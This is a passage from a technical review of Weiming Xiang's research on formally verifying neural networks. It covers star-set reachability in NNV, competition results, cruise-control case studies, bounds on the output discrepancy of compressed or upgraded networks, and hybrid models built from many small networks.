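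The robot arm was again the test case. With 1,000 simulations, the new method used 397 cells and took 0.14 seconds, compared with 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds for a uniform grid with the same tolerance. Both methods gave the same output range, inside the permitted rectangle. The saving applies to computing a tight range. Specification-guided bisection had needed only 15 cells to check whether the arm was safe.

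The printed algorithm contains an error that affects its soundness. It removes a cell from its list before examining it, and if that cell is already too small to divide, it stops without adding the cell's outputs to the result. A correct implementation must include them.

Xiang and colleagues then verified a cruise control system in which a network with two layers of 20 tanh neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds. The car in front brakes at 2 m/s², and for 5 seconds the following car must stay behind it by at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. Using CORA to handle the cars' motion, they found the system safe. This was an easy case because the cars start at least 83 metres apart at about 30 m/s, when the required distance is about 52 metres. A rough calculation from the paper's equations suggests that the gap would stay above the limit even if the following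 car never slowed down. The proof shows that the network does not speed up dangerously, but it is weak evidence that the network brakes well.

### NNV's cruise control study

Tran and colleagues used a harder version in the NNV paper. The lead car brakes at 5 m/s², the cars start about 60 metres apart, and the controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. They divided the lead car's starting speed into six bands between 24 and 30 m/s. With a linear model of the cars, NNV proved the system safe for the three bands from 27 m/s upwards and found it unsafe for the three below. The six analyses took 84 seconds in total.

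Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, which makes the model nonlinear. The analysis took about 23 times as long, and every band became unsafe. They call this "surprising" and suggest that the controller performs worse because it was trained on the linear model. The size of the change is hard to explain, because at 30 m/s the friction alters a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², which changes the distance travelled in 5 seconds by roughly half a metre, and it acts on both cars. The earlier "safe" results may have only narrowly met the safety condition, or the two analyses may have differed in some other way.

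### Where NNV and star sets stand now

Development of NNV continued at Vanderbilt. Diego Manzanas Lopez, Tran and two colleagues published NNV 2.0 in 2023, and Xiang was not a named author. The tool now also covers recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural differential equations.

NNV entered the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked it fifth of seven tools:

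| Tool | Score | ACAS Xu problems solved (of 186) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 185 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 183 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 110 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 186 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 161 |

The tool nnenum also uses stars and ImageStars, and it solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes each, so NNV's low figure does not reflect a weakness of star sets in general. The strongest tools instead pass linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. NNV ran its star methods on ordinary processors.

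NNV's fifth place also depends on a doubtful result. On the 200 CIFAR-100 image problems, NNV reported 190 properties as proved, far more than any other tool, but the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. Those add up to 219, so the two tools must have given conflicting answers on at least 19 problems. In a second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and the tool fell to sixth. For some problems, NNV had used a newer technique that offers only probabilistic guarantees. The competition report does not identify which method produced the 19 answers, so they do not establish a fault in the star algorithms.

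The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it, nnenum solved 15 and NNV solved one. The problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, so their difficulty did not depend on network size alone.

A separate event, ARCH-COMP, compares tools for control loops without ranking them. NNV took part in earlier years but not in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 event had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to control systems. The controllers are far smaller than VGG16. The one in the cruise control benchmark still has five layers of 20 neurons, and one that steers a simple car has a single hidden layer of 500.

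## Compressed and upgraded networks, 2019 to 2026

A safety proof covers one network with one set of weights, so it no longer applies if an engineer retrains the network or shrinks it to fit a cheaper chip. Much of Xiang's work at Augusta addresses this problem.

In 2022 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Xiang a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. It runs until May 2027 and is worth $498,985, according to Augusta University. According to NSF's project summary, *Enabling Trustworthy Upgrades of Machine-Learning Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems*, upgrades are risky for two reasons. Learned components are fragile, so a change meant as an improvement can make a safe system unsafe. The usual procedure also treats verification and upgrading as separate steps, but a system that learns while it runs does not pause for verification.

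Most of the later methods take two fixed networks, an original and a changed version, and estimate how far apart their outputs can be.

### Approximate bisimulation

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in the input set. The smallest such ε is the maximal discrepancy between the networks. (The printed definition asks for the largest such ε, which would be infinite, but the formula used in the computation is correct.)

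To find ε, they merge the two networks into one:

1. Both networks receive the same input.
2. Their layers run side by side, with zero weights between them, so neither network affects the other.
3. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged.
4. A final layer subtracts one output from the other.

The reachable set of the merged network contains every possible difference between the two networks' outputs, so an ordinary reachability tool can compute ε. Xiang and Shao used NNV for this, then verified the smaller network with its output set widened by ε in every direction. If the widened set avoids the unsafe region, the larger network is safe too.

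Suppose an engineer simplifies the small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), by dropping the second neuron, h2. The two networks' outputs differ by h2, which lies between 0 and 1, so ε = 1. The simplified network's output ranges from 0 to 1, and widening that range by ε on each side gives [−1, 2]. This proves that the original satisfies y < 2.5 but not y < 1.6, although both are true. Like interval arithmetic, the widening treats h1 and h2 as independent.

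The result also depends on how tightly the tool analyses the merged network, which contains a copy of h1 from each original. In an exact analysis the two copies cancel and ε is 1. NNV's approximate star method bounds each copy with its own triangle, so the copies cancel only partly and ε rises to 1.5. With interval arithmetic, ε is 2.

### The ACAS Xu speed-up

Xiang and Shao tried the method on 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, using property 3. They replaced each network, which had six layers of 50 neurons, with a network that had two layers of 10 neurons.

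| Result from the compressed network | Networks | Time on compressed networks | Time on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 18 | 7 s | 446 s |
| Uncertain | 9 | 6 s | 1,792 s |

Analyzing the compressed networks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 for the originals. But the nine uncertain cases still need a full analysis of the original network, which reduces the saving to about 19%. Three of the nine were unsafe. The other six were safe but account for about 80% of the original running time, so the method failed on most of the networks where saving time would have been most useful. It verified every safe network with an ε of 0.0254 or less and none with an ε of 0.0369 or more.

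Even the 19% may be too generous, because the reported times probably exclude computing ε. Xiang and Shao do not specify whether they include it, but no compressed network took more than 1.3 seconds. The merged network contains the whole original, so computing ε exactly is at least as hard as analysing the original exactly. The approach makes more sense when one value of ε can be used for many safety specifications over the same inputs.

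For an upgrade, the old network can be used to verify the new one. If the old network's output set is known and is still safe when widened by ε, the new network is also safe.

### Measuring a compressed image network

In *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, Mo and Xiang (2024) used ImageStars to extend the merging method to image networks. According to the paper, Zihao Mo did the investigation, wrote the software and the first draft, and validated the results, while Xiang contributed the concept, supervision and editing. Both worked on the methodology.

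Their main test was a version of VGG16 with 7.9 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely, cut the network from 30 to 7.6 megabytes. Accuracy even rose slightly, from 80% to 81%. Mo and Xiang then took one picture of an airplane, let a small patch in the top left corner vary by up to 0.05 either way, and computed the range of each class score:

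| Class | Original score | Range for the quantised network |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 16.0 | 43.1 to 46.6 |
| Deer | 3.5 | 8.6 to 10.3 |
| Cat | −9.1 | −24.1 to −22.4 |
| Dog | −15.0 | −44.8 to −41.4 |

Networks with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different outputs. Mo and Xiang concluded that this type of quantisation is unsuitable for safety-critical use, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one image. The airplane score stays far above the others throughout the range, so the analysis proves that the quantised network classifies this picture correctly under every allowed change. Much of the discrepancy looks like a change of scale, since these four scores all grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. That would matter if another program used the scores directly, but not if it used only the winning class.

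The computation took about 20 minutes, but when the two networks disagreed about an image, it could take up to ten hours or run out of memory. Such a method can check an upgrade before installation but is too slow for a network that learns while it runs.

### Repairing the compressed network

If the discrepancy is too large, it can be reduced by retraining the compressed network. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) compute the discrepancy for each output, then use the compressed network's outputs, shifted a fraction of that distance towards the original's, as training targets. They repeat this until the discrepancy has fallen by a third or ten rounds have passed. They warn that shifting the outputs the whole distance at once tends to cause overfitting.

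They tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Compression had reduced its size from 855 to 226 kilobytes and its accuracy from 98% to 91%. Repair restored the accuracy to 98% without making the network larger. Across ten test images, the average discrepancy fell from about 0.61 to 0.10. The bounds on the discrepancy cover only the chosen variations around those ten images, whereas the 98% accuracy is an ordinary test result. The experiment did not compare the repair with the same amount of ordinary training, so it does not show how much of the recovery came from using the discrepancy.

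Mo, Yang and Xiang, in *Discrepancy-Based Knowledge Distillation for Image Classification Restoration*, tried a different approach in 2024. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The usual version also rewards the student for giving the correct class a high score, which can pull its outputs away from the teacher's. Their version removes that reward and adjusts the teacher's scores by half the computed discrepancy. They compared it with ordinary distillation and with the earlier retraining method:

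| Network | Discrepancy before | Ordinary distillation | New distillation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feedforward | 11.4 | 13.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 26.6 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 17.0 | 1,092.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The new distillation did clearly better than the ordinary kind, but retraining did better still on two of the three networks, though with other settings distillation matched it on the VGG network. Each discrepancy was measured around one image in which a single pixel could change by 0.05 either way. On the VGG network, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with the new distillation and to 66% with the ordinary kind. A smaller discrepancy around one image does not justify losing ten points of accuracy elsewhere, so repair methods need to be tested on both measures.

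In a related paper from the same year, *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues derive a relationship between ε and the part of the distillation loss that measures how well the student imitates the teacher.

The newest tools in this line are MaxDNet, which verifies and restores compressed networks, and EqBaB, which checks equivalence by bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. Xiang (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Upgrades of Machine-Learning Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems*, presented both on a conference poster. Slides from the same period, Xiang, in *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, describe a broader test than the published papers: four quantisation and four pruning methods, applied to an MNIST network and to VGG16, with discrepancies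 computed both by star sets and by bound propagation. (Pruning removes neurons or connections.)

### Other work on comparing networks

Other researchers had studied the same problem before Xiang and Shao. *NeuroDiff* (2020) takes two networks, a box of inputs and a tolerance ε, and bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons, layer by layer. The two copies of h1 cause no overestimate here, because their difference is zero from the start. Merging the networks and analysing the result with a general tool is simpler and works for networks of different shapes, but an approximate analysis can lose the information that the two copies are equal.

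No method is likely to be fast in every case, because deciding whether two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. This means, roughly, that when the answer is no, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but there may not be when the answer is yes. The evidence for a no is the on/off pattern of the neurons at an input where the networks differ by more than ε, as in Sälzer and Lange's argument for a single network. The problem is at least as hard as verifying one network, since the second network could output the same number for every input, and the check would then be whether the first network's output always stays within ε of that number.

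*Revisiting Differential Verification* studies which kinds of equivalence this neuron-by-neuron reasoning can prove efficiently. This matters for image classifiers like the airplane example, where a user may care only that the networks choose the same class, even if their scores differ.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the proof from the original network. When a logic-based solver verifies that network, it finds combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. MUC-G4 uses these conflicts to rule out parts of the search when it verifies the compressed version. This suits upgrades well, because verifying the old version shortens the verification of the new one. Xiang's discrepancy methods reuse the old verdict but have to analyse both networks to find ε.

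### Several small networks instead of one

Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to replace the large network with several small ones. Xiang and colleagues do this for networks that predict how a physical system moves. They divide the possible states into cells and train a small network on the data from each cell. At every step, the model uses the network for the cell that contains the current state. The result is a switched system, the kind of system Xiang studied in his early research, with neural networks as its modes.

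Each step of the reachability analysis therefore involves only small networks. If the set of possible states overlaps several cells, the method splits it along their borders, passes each piece through the network for its cell and combines the results.

In *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023) tested the idea on a simulated system that settles into a repeating loop. They compared 12 networks of 20 neurons with a single network of 200. The small networks had less than half the error (0.035 against 0.082) and trained in parallel in 0.32 seconds, against 4.35 for the large one. Their reachable set over 200 time steps was also tighter and took less time to compute.

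The handwriting tests were less one-sided. Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, used recordings of people drawing 30 shapes. Their method keeps halving cells as long as this spreads the data more evenly among them, then merges cells that one small network can handle. For one shape, this reduced 37 cells to 12. The paper prints results for four shapes:

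| Shape | Training time, small networks | Training time, one network | Error, small networks (×10⁻⁵) | Error, one network (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khamesh | 0.71 ms | 14.8 ms | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| L shape | 0.78 ms | 38.4 ms | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MultiModels 1 | 0.56 ms | 20.8 ms | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| MultiModels 2 | 0.62 ms | 26.6 ms | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Training took 2% to 5% as long as it did for the single network, but the error was about four to five times as high, which weakens any conclusion about the real motion.

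Xiang's 2025 slides list percentages for handwriting that range from 3.6% for a C shape down to 0.08% for a spoon. They appear under the heading "Time", beside a remark that computation time is reduced, but the slides do not specify which computation. They do not appear to be the training times above, since the slides list 1.5% for the L shape and the paper's figures work out at 2.0%. They may refer to reachability analysis or to a different set of runs. The slides also report the best accuracy on a benchmark for a six-joint industrial robot, where the model predicts the next tenth of a second from the previous 2.4 seconds.

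The 2024 paper then turns the model into a map of cells, with an arrow from one cell to another wherever the computed reachable set allows the move. Standard logic tools can check properties of the map without repeating the reachability analysis. The arrows cover every move the model can make and may include some it can't, so only a finding that a cell is unreachable is certain. In the paper's example, Yang and colleagues checked whether the system could ever enter a particular cell and got a yes, which may be a false alarm.

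### Public statements and the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant

When Augusta University announced the CAREER award, Xiang told the university that a safety-critical system needs "some verification and design before we can allow that version to be uploaded". Xiang said the project aimed to develop efficient procedures for maintaining formal safety guarantees throughout a system's life, and the plans included trials with flying drones. The longer-term goal is for machines to adapt themselves in open environments while remaining trustworthy. Xiang was discussing machines such as cars and drones, not risks from advanced AI or government regulation of it.

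NSF also funded Xiang under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, in a joint project led by Hoang-Dung Tran, then at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Augusta University lists Xiang's part as running from December 2023 to November 2026. The project aimed to develop a language for writing safety specifications, verification methods that need less memory, and ways to assess whole systems as well as single networks. All three cover both qualitative safety, a yes-or-no result, and quantitative safety, a number such as the probability of a violation.

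According to the 2025 slides, Xiang's contribution was to make networks easier to verify through trustworthy compression and the small networks with switching. The plan for the following year was to combine both with ProStar, a framework from Tran's side of the project, and apply them to cyber-physical systems.
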